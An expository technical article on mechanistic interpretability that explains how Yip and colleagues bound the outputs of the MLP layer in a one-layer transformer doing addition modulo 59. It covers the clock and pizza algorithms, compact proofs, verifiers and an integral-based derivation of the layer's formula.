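# Proving bounds on a neural network layer's outputs from an interpretation of its weights

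## The layer to be bounded and what was known about it

A bound on a neural network layer is a guarantee about its outputs that holds for every input the layer can receive. When there are few possible inputs, running the layer on all of them and recording the worst result gives an exact bound. Most networks have far too many possible inputs for this, and testing a sample doesn't guarantee anything about the others. The problem is to find out what can be guaranteed about a trained layer's outputs without trying every input.

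One way to bound a layer's outputs is to calculate from its weights, assuming the worst case at each step. Such calculations are quick, but they usually allow such a wide range of outputs that they rule out almost nothing. An interpretation, meaning a human-readable formula for what the layer computes, can narrow the range. If the formula is approximately correct, a short calculation may be enough to show that the layer's outputs always stay close to it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, tried this on one layer of a small network that adds whole numbers.

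### Weights, neurons and logits

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, so researchers who want to know it have to work it out from the weights. They call this reverse-engineering, or mechanistic interpretability.

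The layer to be bounded is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices, together with its incoming and outgoing weights, is a neuron. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's final output is a list of scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

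ReLU makes the layer hard to summarise. Two matrices applied in succession are equivalent to a single matrix, so a stack of purely linear layers is no harder to describe than one layer. In a comparison by Yip and colleagues, a complete description of a chain of k square matrices of width m takes m² numbers, or k times m² if there are nonlinear functions between the matrices.

### A network that adds modulo 59

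Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Modulo 59, the sum of 40 and 30 is 11, because 70 minus 59 is 11. Each of the two inputs can take 59 values, which gives 3,481 input pairs, few enough that a computer can check any claim about the network against all of them. This makes modular addition a good test case for methods meant for networks with too many possible inputs to list.

The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, with a single layer. Its input is a sequence of three symbols: the number a, the number b and an equals sign. An embedding step replaces each symbol with a list of 128 numbers, the model dimension. An attention step then moves information between positions. An ordinary transformer computes, for each input, how much each position passes on to the others. Yip and colleagues instead used "constant attention", fixing the proportion at one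 half, so the position of the equals sign receives equal contributions from a and b. An MLP layer with 512 neurons follows, and a last matrix turns its output into 59 logits. They trained on 80% of the pairs for 10,000 passes through the data, long enough for the network to get all 3,481 pairs right. They repeated the training from 151 random starting points and examined one resulting network, their "mainline" model, most closely.

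Because attention is constant, the logits have a simple form. Write u(i, a) for what the number a contributes to neuron i, and W(c, i) for the weight with which neuron i adds to the score of answer c. Then

logit(a, b, c) ≈ Σᵢ W(c, i) · ReLU(½ u(i, a) + ½ u(i, b)),

where the sum runs over the 512 neurons. The sign is "approximately equal" because the formula leaves out a path, the skip connection, that carries information around the MLP layer. In most of the networks they trained, that path accounts for less than 3% of the variance of the logits.

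The formula also shows that the ReLU is the only nonlinear step in combining a and b. Their contributions are added inside the ReLU, and each logit is a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs. Without the ReLU, each logit would be the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b, and no scores of that kind can rank the correct answer first for every pair.

### Placing numbers on a circle

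Numbers modulo 59 behave like the hours on a clock face with 59 hours, and a Fourier frequency is a way of spacing them around it. Frequency 1 puts each number 1/59 of a turn after the previous one. Frequency 12 puts each number 12/59 of a turn after the previous one, so consecutive numbers are far apart, while 5 is just 1/59 of a turn past 0 because five steps make 60/59 of a turn. Since 59 is prime, every number still has a different position.

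Addition becomes rotation at any of these frequencies. For example, 20 + 45 is 65, or 6 modulo 59. At frequency 12, ignoring full turns, 20 is 4/59 of a turn past zero and 45 is 9/59 of a turn past zero. The two rotations add up to 13/59 of a turn, which is the position of 6.

A network can store such a position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The number a has coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka), where k is the angle of a single step. At frequency 12, k is 2π × 12/59. Trained networks rely on only a few frequencies, called key frequencies. In the mainline network of Yip and colleagues, these are 12, 18, 21 and 22.

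### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, were the first to recover this circular scheme in detail. They wanted to explain grokking, the sudden jump in accuracy on unseen examples that some small networks show long after they have memorised their training examples. Their transformer added modulo 113 and had ordinary attention. The algorithm they described, now usually known as the "clock", has three steps:

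1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as cos(ka), sin(ka), cos(kb) and sin(kb).
2. Attention and the MLP layer together produce the coordinates of the sum, using identities such as cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb).
3. The final matrix compares the result with each candidate answer c.

The contribution of one frequency to the logit is then proportional to

cos(k(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum.

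A single frequency separates the right answer from the wrong ones poorly. At frequency 12 modulo 59, an answer that is 5 too high scores 0.99, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 18 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so its two scores nearly cancel when added. Nanda and colleagues give the same kind of example for their network, which used five key frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. When they deleted all the other frequencies from the logits, the loss, which measures the network's error, fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised it considerably.

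### The pizza algorithm

The second step of the clock requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and attention is the natural place for a transformer to do that. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 with constant attention, which cannot compute this product, and found that the networks used a different procedure.

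The embedding again puts a and b on a circle. Constant attention then averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. A standard identity puts this midpoint at

cos(k(a−b)/2) · (cos(k(a+b)/2), sin(k(a+b)/2)).

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through the centre, some on one side and some on the other. The possible sums thus divide the disc into thin pairs of opposite slices, hence the name. What remains is to double the angle, from k(a+b)/2 to k(a+b). Doubling also merges the two opposite directions that belong to the same sum, because half a turn doubled is a full turn. This is the MLP layer's job. Its output has the form |cos(k(a−b)/2)| · (cos(k(a+b)), sin(k(a+b))), and comparison with each answer c gives the logit

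|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. When the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the factor is close to zero. All 59 logits from that frequency are then close to zero too, so the correct answer's logit is only slightly larger than the others.

Two numbers that differ by 27 show the effect. At frequency 12 they sit 29/59 of a turn apart, nearly opposite.

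| Key frequency | Pizza factor when a and b differ by 27 | Clock score of an answer 5 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 18 | 0.73 | −0.99 |
| 21 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Frequency 12 contributes almost nothing for this pair, but the other three frequencies compensate. With equal weight on all four, the correct answer scores about 2.1 (it would score 4 under the clock), and the answer that is 5 too high scores about 0.01.

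Zhong and colleagues observed this dependence on a − b directly. When they kept only one circle of a constant-attention network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the failures were concentrated at particular values of a − b. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. They also trained networks with various levels of attention between constant and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger.

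The match is less close for a complete network. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the full logits of their mainline model, and the clock formula did better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from the |x|/2 term in ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the pizza formula did better, with 0.99 against 0.85. They attribute the discrepancy to smaller frequency components in the neurons, which help where the pizza factor is weak.

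Researchers now dispute whether clock and pizza are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to neurons of a single frequency in the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock model and the pizza model, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, and the points filled the same disc of midpoints. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method and interprets both kinds of model as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the classical result that recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. The dispute mostly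 concerns networks with trained attention. When attention is constant, the neurons receive a sum of two embeddings by construction, so the pizza description of their input holds whichever side is right.

### The step nobody had explained

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, counts the algorithm for modular addition as recovered. That is fair for the overall scheme but less so for the MLP layer. Earlier papers had established the layer's inputs and outputs, but had not shown how its 512 ReLUs compute the outputs from the inputs.

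Nanda and colleagues showed that the final matrix reads the neurons along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. They recorded the neurons' activity across the input pairs and found that, along each direction, cos(k(a+b)) or sin(k(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance. They also found that 433 of the 512 individual neurons were well approximated by a quadratic expression in sines and cosines of one frequency. These formulas describe the recorded activity well, but they are not derived from the weights, and a fit that explains 95% of the variance does not limit the error for any particular input.

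Zhong and colleagues partly explained how the layer works, although Yip and colleagues describe this earlier work as treating it as a black box. They pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, so a network can double an angle using two absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The approximation is crude, giving 0.54 at 22.5 degrees where the true value is 0.71, and they reported that trained networks use something more complicated. For one such network, a variant with an additional linear layer, they wrote out the weights of the 44 neurons serving one circle, evaluated the combined function around the circle, and found that it closely follows 8cos(2t + 2). This numerical check confirms the doubling for that network, but it doesn't explain why the 44 weighted terms should add up to a cosine or show how large the error could be in a network with other weights.

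Replacing ReLU with squaring would make the problem much easier, because the identity cos²t = (1 + cos 2t)/2 gives the doubled angle directly. Andrey Gromov published a formula for such networks in 2023, though Yip and colleagues object that he did not sufficiently show that trained networks follow it. ReLU has no such one-line identity. Yip and colleagues found their formula by treating the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral.

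Others have since worked on the same gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, still say that earlier work does not fully explain how single-frequency neurons combine into a solution. They propose that in two-layer networks the neurons' individual errors cancel. Their experiments use ReLU, but most of their theory is for squaring. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves for ReLU that if the weights are perfect cosine waves with randomly chosen shifts, the probability that the network adds correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. That proof concerns weights set by formula in a network of unlimited width. The mainline network has 512 neurons whose weights are only roughly cosine waves, so a guarantee about it has to quantify how far the weights deviate from cosine waves.

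## Stating the guarantee and counting the cost of checking it

Suppose someone proposes a formula F for what the layer computes. For each output of the layer, Yip and colleagues aim for a statement of the form

|layer(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x,

where ε is a limit on the error. To judge whether they manage it, one needs to know what counts as a proof of such a statement and how to measure the work of checking it.

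### The form of the theorem

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the template that Yip and colleagues later applied. Their networks pick the largest of several whole numbers, and their theorems put a floor under accuracy:

average score over all inputs ≥ b.

The score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though any exactly defined measure of performance would do. The proof has two components. The first is a program, C, that takes the weights of a network and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, Q, that this number is a valid bound whatever the weights are:

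C(weights) ≤ average score, for all possible weights.

Running C on the trained weights gives b. The complete proof consists of Q and a step-by-step record of that run. For a bound on a layer's error, the inequality is reversed. C returns ε, and Q proves that the error is at most ε.

In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that in practice C is an ordinary function in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. He and his colleagues worked out Q with pen and paper, although a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs mechanically) could also handle it.

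Q refers to no particular weights, so a mathematician writes it once and it covers every network of the same design. This let Gross and colleagues run the same programs on 151 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Only the run of C is specific to one network. That run also makes up nearly all of the proof's length, because C has to work through all the weights and Q fills only a few pages. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a proof's length by the number of steps C needs, so a short proof is one that a computer can check quickly.

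These proofs are all incomplete because Q concerns exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues note that a finished proof would need two more error terms, one for rounding in C and one for rounding in the network. They expect existing methods to supply both but leave that to later work.

### Verifiers and false interpretations

So far C receives only the weights. If an interpretation is to help, the program has to receive that as well. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, worked with small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They define a verifier as a program V that takes the weights θ, a description G of the task and an interpretation π, written out as a string of symbols. It must satisfy

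V(θ, G, π) ≤ accuracy of the network, for every θ and every π.

Soundness is the requirement that the bound hold for "every π", even if the interpretation is wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that without this requirement, π could be just a claimed accuracy, true or false, and V could return it.

With a sound verifier, a bad interpretation makes the bound looser but never false. Suppose a layer with a single neuron computes ReLU(3x) for x between 0 and 1, and the interpretation wrongly describes it as ReLU(2x). A program that used the interpretation without checking it would report that the output never exceeds 2, but the output at x = 1 is 3. A sound verifier compares the weight in the interpretation with the real one, finds that they differ by 1, and reports that the output stays within 1 of ReLU(2x) and so never exceeds 3. If the interpretation were ReLU(50x), the same verifier would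 report an upper bound of 97, which is true but too loose to be useful.

Two verifiers need no interpretation. One returns zero for every network, which takes no time and is always valid because accuracy cannot be negative. The other is the brute-force check, which runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Gross pointed out to Filan that one can also run the network on only some of the inputs and count the rest as failures. Running it on half of them proves an accuracy of up to 50%, and each further input adds a little to both the bound and the computation. He treats this tradeoff as the baseline for proofs that use no understanding of the network. An interpretation is useful if it proves a higher bound with the same computation, or the same bound with less.

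Testing only some of the inputs can't prove a worst-case bound like the one on ε, because the largest error may occur on an untested input.

### What brute force costs

The MLP layer of the modular-addition network has 512 neurons, each with 128 incoming and 128 outgoing weights. That makes two matrices of 65,536 weights, or 131,072 in all. Running the layer on one input uses each weight in one multiplication, so running it on all 3,481 pairs takes

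3,481 × 131,072 ≈ 460 million multiplications.

Yip and colleagues set themselves a different target, a number of steps proportional to the weights plus the inputs:

131,072 + 3,481 ≈ 135,000.

The ratio is about 3,400 to 1. A careful programmer could achieve part of this reduction without interpreting the weights. Because attention is constant, the contributions of a and b to each neuron add, and can be tabulated in 59 passes through the first matrix. The order of a and b doesn't matter, which leaves 1,770 distinct pairs for the second matrix. These shortcuts reduce the count from 460 million to about 120 million. They follow from the network's design and would work just as well with random weights.

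A program needs at least linear time to give a useful guarantee. If it skips an outgoing weight of some neuron, it must return the same ε for two networks that differ only in that weight. If the weight is small in one network and a million in the other, their outputs are far apart on any input that activates the neuron, and no finite ε near the formula works for both. The argument fails only for weights that other weights make irrelevant, such as the incoming weights of a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The 3,481 extra steps allow the program to do something once per input, such as looking up the correct answer. Yip and colleagues call this total the information-theoretic limit.

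Their central calculation takes even fewer steps, in proportion to 512 neurons plus 59 points, but it starts from each neuron's frequency and phase rather than the raw matrices. Computing these directly means filling in the table of contributions just mentioned, which takes 59 × 65,536, or about 3.9 million, multiplications. That is less than a hundredth of the brute-force count but nearly thirty times the linear target. Yip and colleagues say they have not yet completed a description of the whole network that a program could check in linear time.

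Growth rates can overstate a method's advantage on small problems. The running time of Wu and colleagues' brute-force check grows with the cube of the number of rearrangements, and that of their interpretation-based verifier grows with the square. For five objects, which have 120 rearrangements, the brute-force check averaged 2.20 seconds and the verifier 0.75 seconds. That is about a threefold speedup, far less than the 120-fold speedup the growth rates might suggest. Gross and colleagues report both the growth rate and an estimated count of arithmetic operations, which guards against such overstatement.

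### What the count leaves out

By far the largest omission is the work of finding the interpretation. Gross told Filan that the time a researcher spends studying the network normally doesn't count, and neither does the difficulty of finding any string that the proof includes. This is the usual convention for proofs. For example, the work of checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 doesn't include the time it took to find the factors. Gross and colleagues also apply the convention inside their programs. When a proof needs a matrix broken into simpler pieces, they count only the work of confirming that the pieces multiply back to the original.

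For the network that adds modulo 59, the saving in computation is only theoretical. A modern computer can do 460 million multiplications in about a second or less, while Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools before it can be practical. Running the layer on every pair is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know its error.

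Brute force compares less well as the number of possible inputs grows, because it has to run the network on every one, whereas the work of a calculation on the weights mostly doesn't depend on that number. A network that added three numbers modulo 59 would have 205,379 possible inputs, and one that added four would have about 12 million, but the number of weights wouldn't grow 59-fold with each extra number.

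Gross told Filan that he first sets a limit on how many steps a proof may take, for example one that grows with the square of the vocabulary size. He then asks how much of the network's behaviour he can capture by splitting the inputs into cases within that limit.

### Fast bounds that need no interpretation

Interval arithmetic gives a bound in linear time, though the bound may be too loose to be useful. It replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Multiplying a range by a positive weight scales both ends, and multiplying by a negative weight also swaps them. Adding ranges means adding the lower ends and the upper ends separately. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it can be applied to each end separately. Given a box, meaning a range for each input coordinate, the calculation produces a range for each output that is certain to hold for every point in the box. This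 takes about as much computation as running the layer twice.

A layer of four neurons is enough to show the weakness. Its inputs are the coordinates of a point on a circle, p = cos t and q = sin t, and its output is

ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p) + ReLU(q) + ReLU(−q).

This is |cos t| + |sin t|, which stays between 1 and √2 (about 1.41). Interval arithmetic starts with p and q each between −1 and 1. The four ReLU inputs then also lie between −1 and 1, so the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 4.

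The calculation does not use two facts. First, ReLU(p) and ReLU(−p) can never both be positive, but the ranges are computed independently, so the upper bound of 4 corresponds to all four neurons being fully active at once. Second, (p, q) lies on the circle, but the box also contains points off it. At the box's centre, where p and q are both zero, the output is 0, so no method that starts from the box can rule out an output of 0.

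Multiplying Lipschitz constants gives another bound that takes little compute. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its value can change as its input changes. For ReLU it is 1. For a matrix, it is at most the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which can be computed in one pass over the weights. The product of the constants of successive steps bounds the constant of the whole layer. In the example, each matrix has a bound of 2, so the bound for the layer is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, although the layer's output never changes by more than √2 times the distance the input moves. At t = 0 the output is 1, and every other point on the circle is at most a distance of 2 away, so the output must lie between 1 − 8 = −7 and 1 + 8 = 9. The product allows for the worst case, in which the direction the first matrix stretches most is also the one the second matrix stretches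 most, and every ReLU passes its input through unchanged.

A better method, which still avoids interpretation, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input instead of constants. For p between −1 and 1, ReLU(p) is at most (1 + p)/2 and ReLU(−p) is at most (1 − p)/2. These two bounds add up to 1 because p cancels, so the two neurons cannot both be fully active. This lowers the upper bound for the whole layer from 4 to 2.

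| Method | Output of the four-neuron layer |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz product | −7 to 9 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 4 |
| Linear bounds | 0 to 2 |
| True range over the whole box | 0 to 2 |
| True range on the circle | 1 to 1.41 |

More neurons make the mismatch worse. For example, with 512 neurons of the form ReLU(cos(t − φ)), phases φ spaced evenly around the circle, and all outgoing weights equal to 1, the true output stays between 162.97 and 162.98 for every t. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to about 652, and linear bounds give 0 to about 326. The output is almost constant because the phases are evenly spaced, but neither method uses the spacing. A person who noticed it could use it in a proof.

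An interpretation also helps with a problem that no refinement of these methods can solve. In the modular-addition network, the logit for answer 5 should be high for some pairs and low for others. A single range covering all 3,481 pairs must include both high and low values, so it cannot show that the network ever answers correctly. However, the difference between the layer and a good formula can be small for all pairs at once. Worst-case arithmetic still gives only a crude bound on this difference, but the crudeness matters less when the difference is small.

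### General-purpose verifiers in 2025 and 2026

An established research field builds software that proves properties of neural networks without interpreting them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the standard problem: given a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, decide whether any permitted input leads to an unsafe output. The software can answer this exactly for ReLU networks, because fixing which neurons are active makes the network linear, and the software can check each case in turn. However, each neuron whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases. Hadad and colleagues note that tools often use approximate bounds instead to save time.

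Gross described the earlier state of the art to Filan as "interval propagation and case analysis". That description still roughly fits the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds of the kind worked out above, adjusts their slopes by numerical optimisation to make them as tight as possible, and splits the problem into cases where they remain too loose. It won the field's annual contest in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and Hadad and colleagues still called it the state of the art in 2026.

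The contest's scoring reflects how seriously the field takes soundness. A correct answer earns 10 points, running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Seven tools made the final ranking, which covered 25 sets of problems. Some had features that the interpretation-based proofs still lack. For example, PyRAT, which placed third, keeps its bounds valid despite rounding in computer arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, despite the effort of recent years.

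A typical question in this field is whether a network's answer stays the same when one input changes slightly. In the contest organisers' example, the tool is given a network that recognises handwritten digits, a single image, and a limit on how much each pixel may change, and it must show that no change within the limit alters the answer. The rules allow up to six hours for a set of problems, or 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100. Other questions include safety conditions for networks that control machines, but robustness to small changes is by far the most studied. Gross and colleagues likewise describe most earlier work as certifying local robustness, with methods that rely on the network's architecture and not on what the network has learned.

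A certificate for 100 images and their surroundings doesn't cover images outside those surroundings. That is good enough for some purposes, since an attacker who makes tiny changes to a known image is a real threat. But it helps little in proving that a network adds correctly, because the inputs to the modular-addition network are separate pairs of numbers, and a sufficiently small neighbourhood of one pair contains no other pair. Certifying all 3,481 neighbourhoods would be the brute-force check done with slower tools.

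## Finding a formula for the layer

Proving that a layer stays close to a formula F requires finding F first. Yip and colleagues looked for regularities in the weights of their mainline network, then worked out what a layer with exactly those regularities would compute if it had infinitely many neurons.

### Each neuron as a pair of waves

Each neuron i has 59 incoming values u(i, a) and 59 outgoing weights W(c, i). A discrete Fourier transform splits any list of 59 numbers into a constant and 29 waves with frequencies 1 to 29. Higher frequencies are unnecessary because, on whole numbers, a cosine of frequency 44 is identical to one of frequency 15 (59 − 44).

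Each wave is a mixture of a cosine and a sine, A cos(ka) + B sin(ka), which equals a single shifted cosine, r cos(ka + φ). The amplitude r = √(A² + B²) is the height of the wave, and the phase φ is the angle by which it is shifted. Yip and colleagues chose this form because phases are angles, which makes circular patterns among the neurons easier to see.

If a single frequency dominates both lists of a neuron, then

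u(i, a) ≈ rᵢ cos(ka + φᵢ) and W(c, i) ≈ rᵢ′ cos(kc + ψᵢ),

so four numbers and a frequency describe the neuron almost completely. Its ReLU receives the average of u(i, a) and u(i, b), and the identity for adding two cosines turns that average into a product:

½ u(i, a) + ½ u(i, b) ≈ rᵢ · cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ).

The factor with a − b is the same for every neuron of frequency k, so only the factor with a + b involves the neuron's phase.

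### Regularities in the mainline network

The weights of the mainline network fit this description well. For most of the 512 neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance of the input to the ReLU and more than 98% of the variance of the outgoing weights. The dominant frequency is almost always the same for a neuron's input and its outgoing weights, so the neurons fall into four groups, one for each key frequency (12, 18, 21 and 22).

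Within a group, the output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ. For frequency 12, a line with slope 2 fits the phases with an R² above 0.99. The relation holds for a neuron's dominant frequency but not in general for the weaker waves mixed in with it.

The input phases also spread around the whole circle. In the frequency-12 group, neighbouring phases are on average 0.054 radians apart, or about 3 degrees, which implies a group of about 116 neurons.

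The doubled phase lets the layer add. When cos(k(a−b)/2) is positive, the neuron with the largest input has phase −k(a+b)/2, which makes its cosine equal 1. Its outgoing wave, cos(kc − k(a+b)), is highest at c = a + b, so this neuron raises the correct answer more than any other answer. Neurons with slightly different phases are slightly less active and most strongly raise answers near the correct one on the circle.

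If cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the neurons on the opposite side of the circle are active instead. Their input phases differ by half a turn, but doubling the phases makes the difference a full turn, so their outgoing waves are the same and they raise the scores of the same answers.

### From a sum to an integral

The neurons of one key frequency together contribute

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU[± cos(k(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

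to the logit of answer c. Here wᵢ is the product of the neuron's two amplitudes, and the sign is that of cos(k(a−b)/2). The sum still has more than a hundred terms, and nothing about it looks like a simple function of a + b.

Yip and colleagues recognised the layer's sum as quadrature, the approximation of an integral by a weighted sum of the function's values at chosen points. If we plot ReLU[± cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) as a curve against φ, each neuron corresponds to a thin rectangle whose height is the curve's value at φᵢ and whose width is proportional to wᵢ. The layer adds up the areas of these rectangles, and the total is close to the area under the curve.

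They call this replacement of a sum by an integral the "infinite-width lens", because a layer with infinitely many evenly spread neurons would compute the area exactly. In general form, it approximates an output of the layer as

Σᵢ wᵢ f(x; ξᵢ) ≈ Z ∫ f(x; ξ) dξ,

where x is the input, ξ is a number that identifies the neuron, and Z is a constant. They list three conditions for it to work:

1. A single number ξ, at least locally, is enough to place the neurons in order.
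2. The weight wᵢ is roughly proportional to the space that neuron i occupies, meaning half the distance between its two neighbours.
3. The function f changes little from one neuron to the next, whatever the input.

In the modular-addition network, ξ is the input phase within a frequency group. One number is enough only because the output phase depends on the input phase. If the two phases were unrelated, the neurons would be scattered over a surface and the sum would approximate a double integral. The weights match the spacing if the phases are evenly spaced and the amplitudes are similar. The function f changes gradually because cosine and ReLU are both continuous.

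Evenly spaced phases make the approximation good even with very few neurons. Take five neurons of equal weight with phases 72 degrees apart, and give them the problem 0 + 0. The score of the correct answer, 0, is then:

| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 72° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

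The products add up to 0.50. Each rectangle is a fifth of a circle wide, or 1.26 radians, so the total area is 0.63. The exact integral is 0.67.

### Working out the integral

Write s for k(a+b)/2 and t for kc. The claim is that, over a full circle,

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(t − 2s).

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Substitute θ = s + φ. The integrand repeats after a full turn, so the integral still runs over one full circle. It becomes ∫ ReLU[cos θ] cos(t − 2s + 2θ) dθ, in which the inputs and the answer appear only through t − 2s.
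2. Expand the second cosine as cos(t − 2s) cos 2θ − sin(t − 2s) sin 2θ. ReLU[cos θ] has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ has opposite values, so the sine term integrates to zero. This leaves cos(t − 2s) · ∫ ReLU[cos θ] cos 2θ dθ.
3. ReLU[cos θ] equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and is zero elsewhere. On that range, cos θ cos 2θ equals ½ cos θ + ½ cos 3θ. The first term integrates to 1 and the second to −1/3, which gives 2/3.

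Since t − 2s is k(c − a − b), the result is (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c)). Multiplying by |cos(k(a−b)/2)| and adding up the key frequencies gives the pizza formula:

F(a, b, c) = Σₖ Zₖ |cos(k(a−b)/2)| cos(k(a+b−c)),

where Zₖ is the overall strength of the group, with the factor 2/3 included. This F has eight adjustable numbers, four frequencies and four strengths. The two tables it summarises, u and W, have 60,416 entries.

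Zhong and colleagues had observed the same output by running their networks. The integral derives it from properties of the weights, so one can calculate how far a deviation in the weights moves the output from F.

The derivation uses ReLU only in the last step. With another activation function, the substitution and the symmetry argument still give cos(k(a+b−c)) times a factor that depends only on a − b. For squaring, this factor is proportional to cos²(k(a−b)/2). Yip and colleagues think parts of the method could carry over to other MLP layers. The method separates the aspect of the input that determines the answer (here the sum) from the aspect that doesn't (the difference), then reorders the neurons so that the remaining integral involves only the irrelevant aspect. They suggest this could help even where the integral has no closed formula.

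### The two halves of ReLU

ReLU(x) is x/2 + |x|/2, so the integral splits in two. Writing δ for t − 2s, the x/2 half is

½ ∫ cos θ cos(δ + 2θ) dθ = ¼ ∫ [cos(δ + θ) + cos(δ + 3θ)] dθ = 0,

because both cosines go through a whole number of cycles. The |x|/2 half is

½ ∫ |cos θ| cos(δ + 2θ) dθ = ½ · (4/3) · cos δ = (2/3) cos δ.

The 4/3 is twice the 2/3 found above because |cos θ| is positive on both halves of the circle. The whole result therefore comes from the absolute value. An appendix to the paper swaps the two results by mistake. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also derives 4/3 in a separate proof.

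The split also explains why the sign of cos(k(a−b)/2) doesn't matter. Reversing the sign of x leaves |x|/2 unchanged and reverses x/2, which integrates to zero either way.

### Doubled frequencies

If every neuron were a pure wave and the phases were perfectly spread, the x/2 half would contribute nothing and the logits would follow the pizza formula exactly. But in the mainline network, the clock formula fits the full logits better, and the pizza formula fits better only for the |x|/2 half. The x/2 half must therefore contribute something, and Yip and colleagues traced its contribution to the second-largest wave in each neuron's input.

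The frequency of that wave is almost always twice the main one. Neurons of frequency 12 have a weaker wave of frequency 24, and neurons of frequency 22 have one of frequency 15, which is equivalent to 44. Its phase is about 2φ + π. If β is its amplitude, it adds

−β cos(k(a−b)) cos(k(a+b) + 2φ)

to the input of the ReLU. This expression varies with 2φ, as the outgoing wave does, so the product of the two doesn't average out around the circle. Through the x/2 half it contributes

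−(π/2) β cos(k(a−b)) cos(k(a+b−c))

to the logit. When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, cos(k(a−b)) is close to −1 and the contribution favours the correct answer. This is where the pizza factor is close to zero. When a and b are equal, the contribution counts against the correct answer, but the pizza factor is then at its maximum.

Frequency 12 is almost useless under the pizza formula for the pair of numbers differing by 27, and this pair shows the size of the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubled wave contributes a quarter as strongly as the main one.

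| Key frequency | Pizza factor | Factor with the doubled wave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 18 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 21 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The factors are now much closer to each other, and if they were all equal the formula would be the clock's.

A product identity gives another view of the same correction:

cos(k(a−b)) cos(k(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(k(2a−c)) + ½ cos(k(2b−c)).

The x/2 half therefore lowers the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. The pizza formula had raised them through the 0.42 cos(k(a−b)) term in |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which equals 0.64 + 0.42 cos(k(a−b)) plus smaller terms. Subtracting that term leaves a nearly constant factor. He and colleagues prove that a network with squaring instead of ReLU approximates a "flawed indicator function" for the correct sum. For squaring, the integral gives a peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b.

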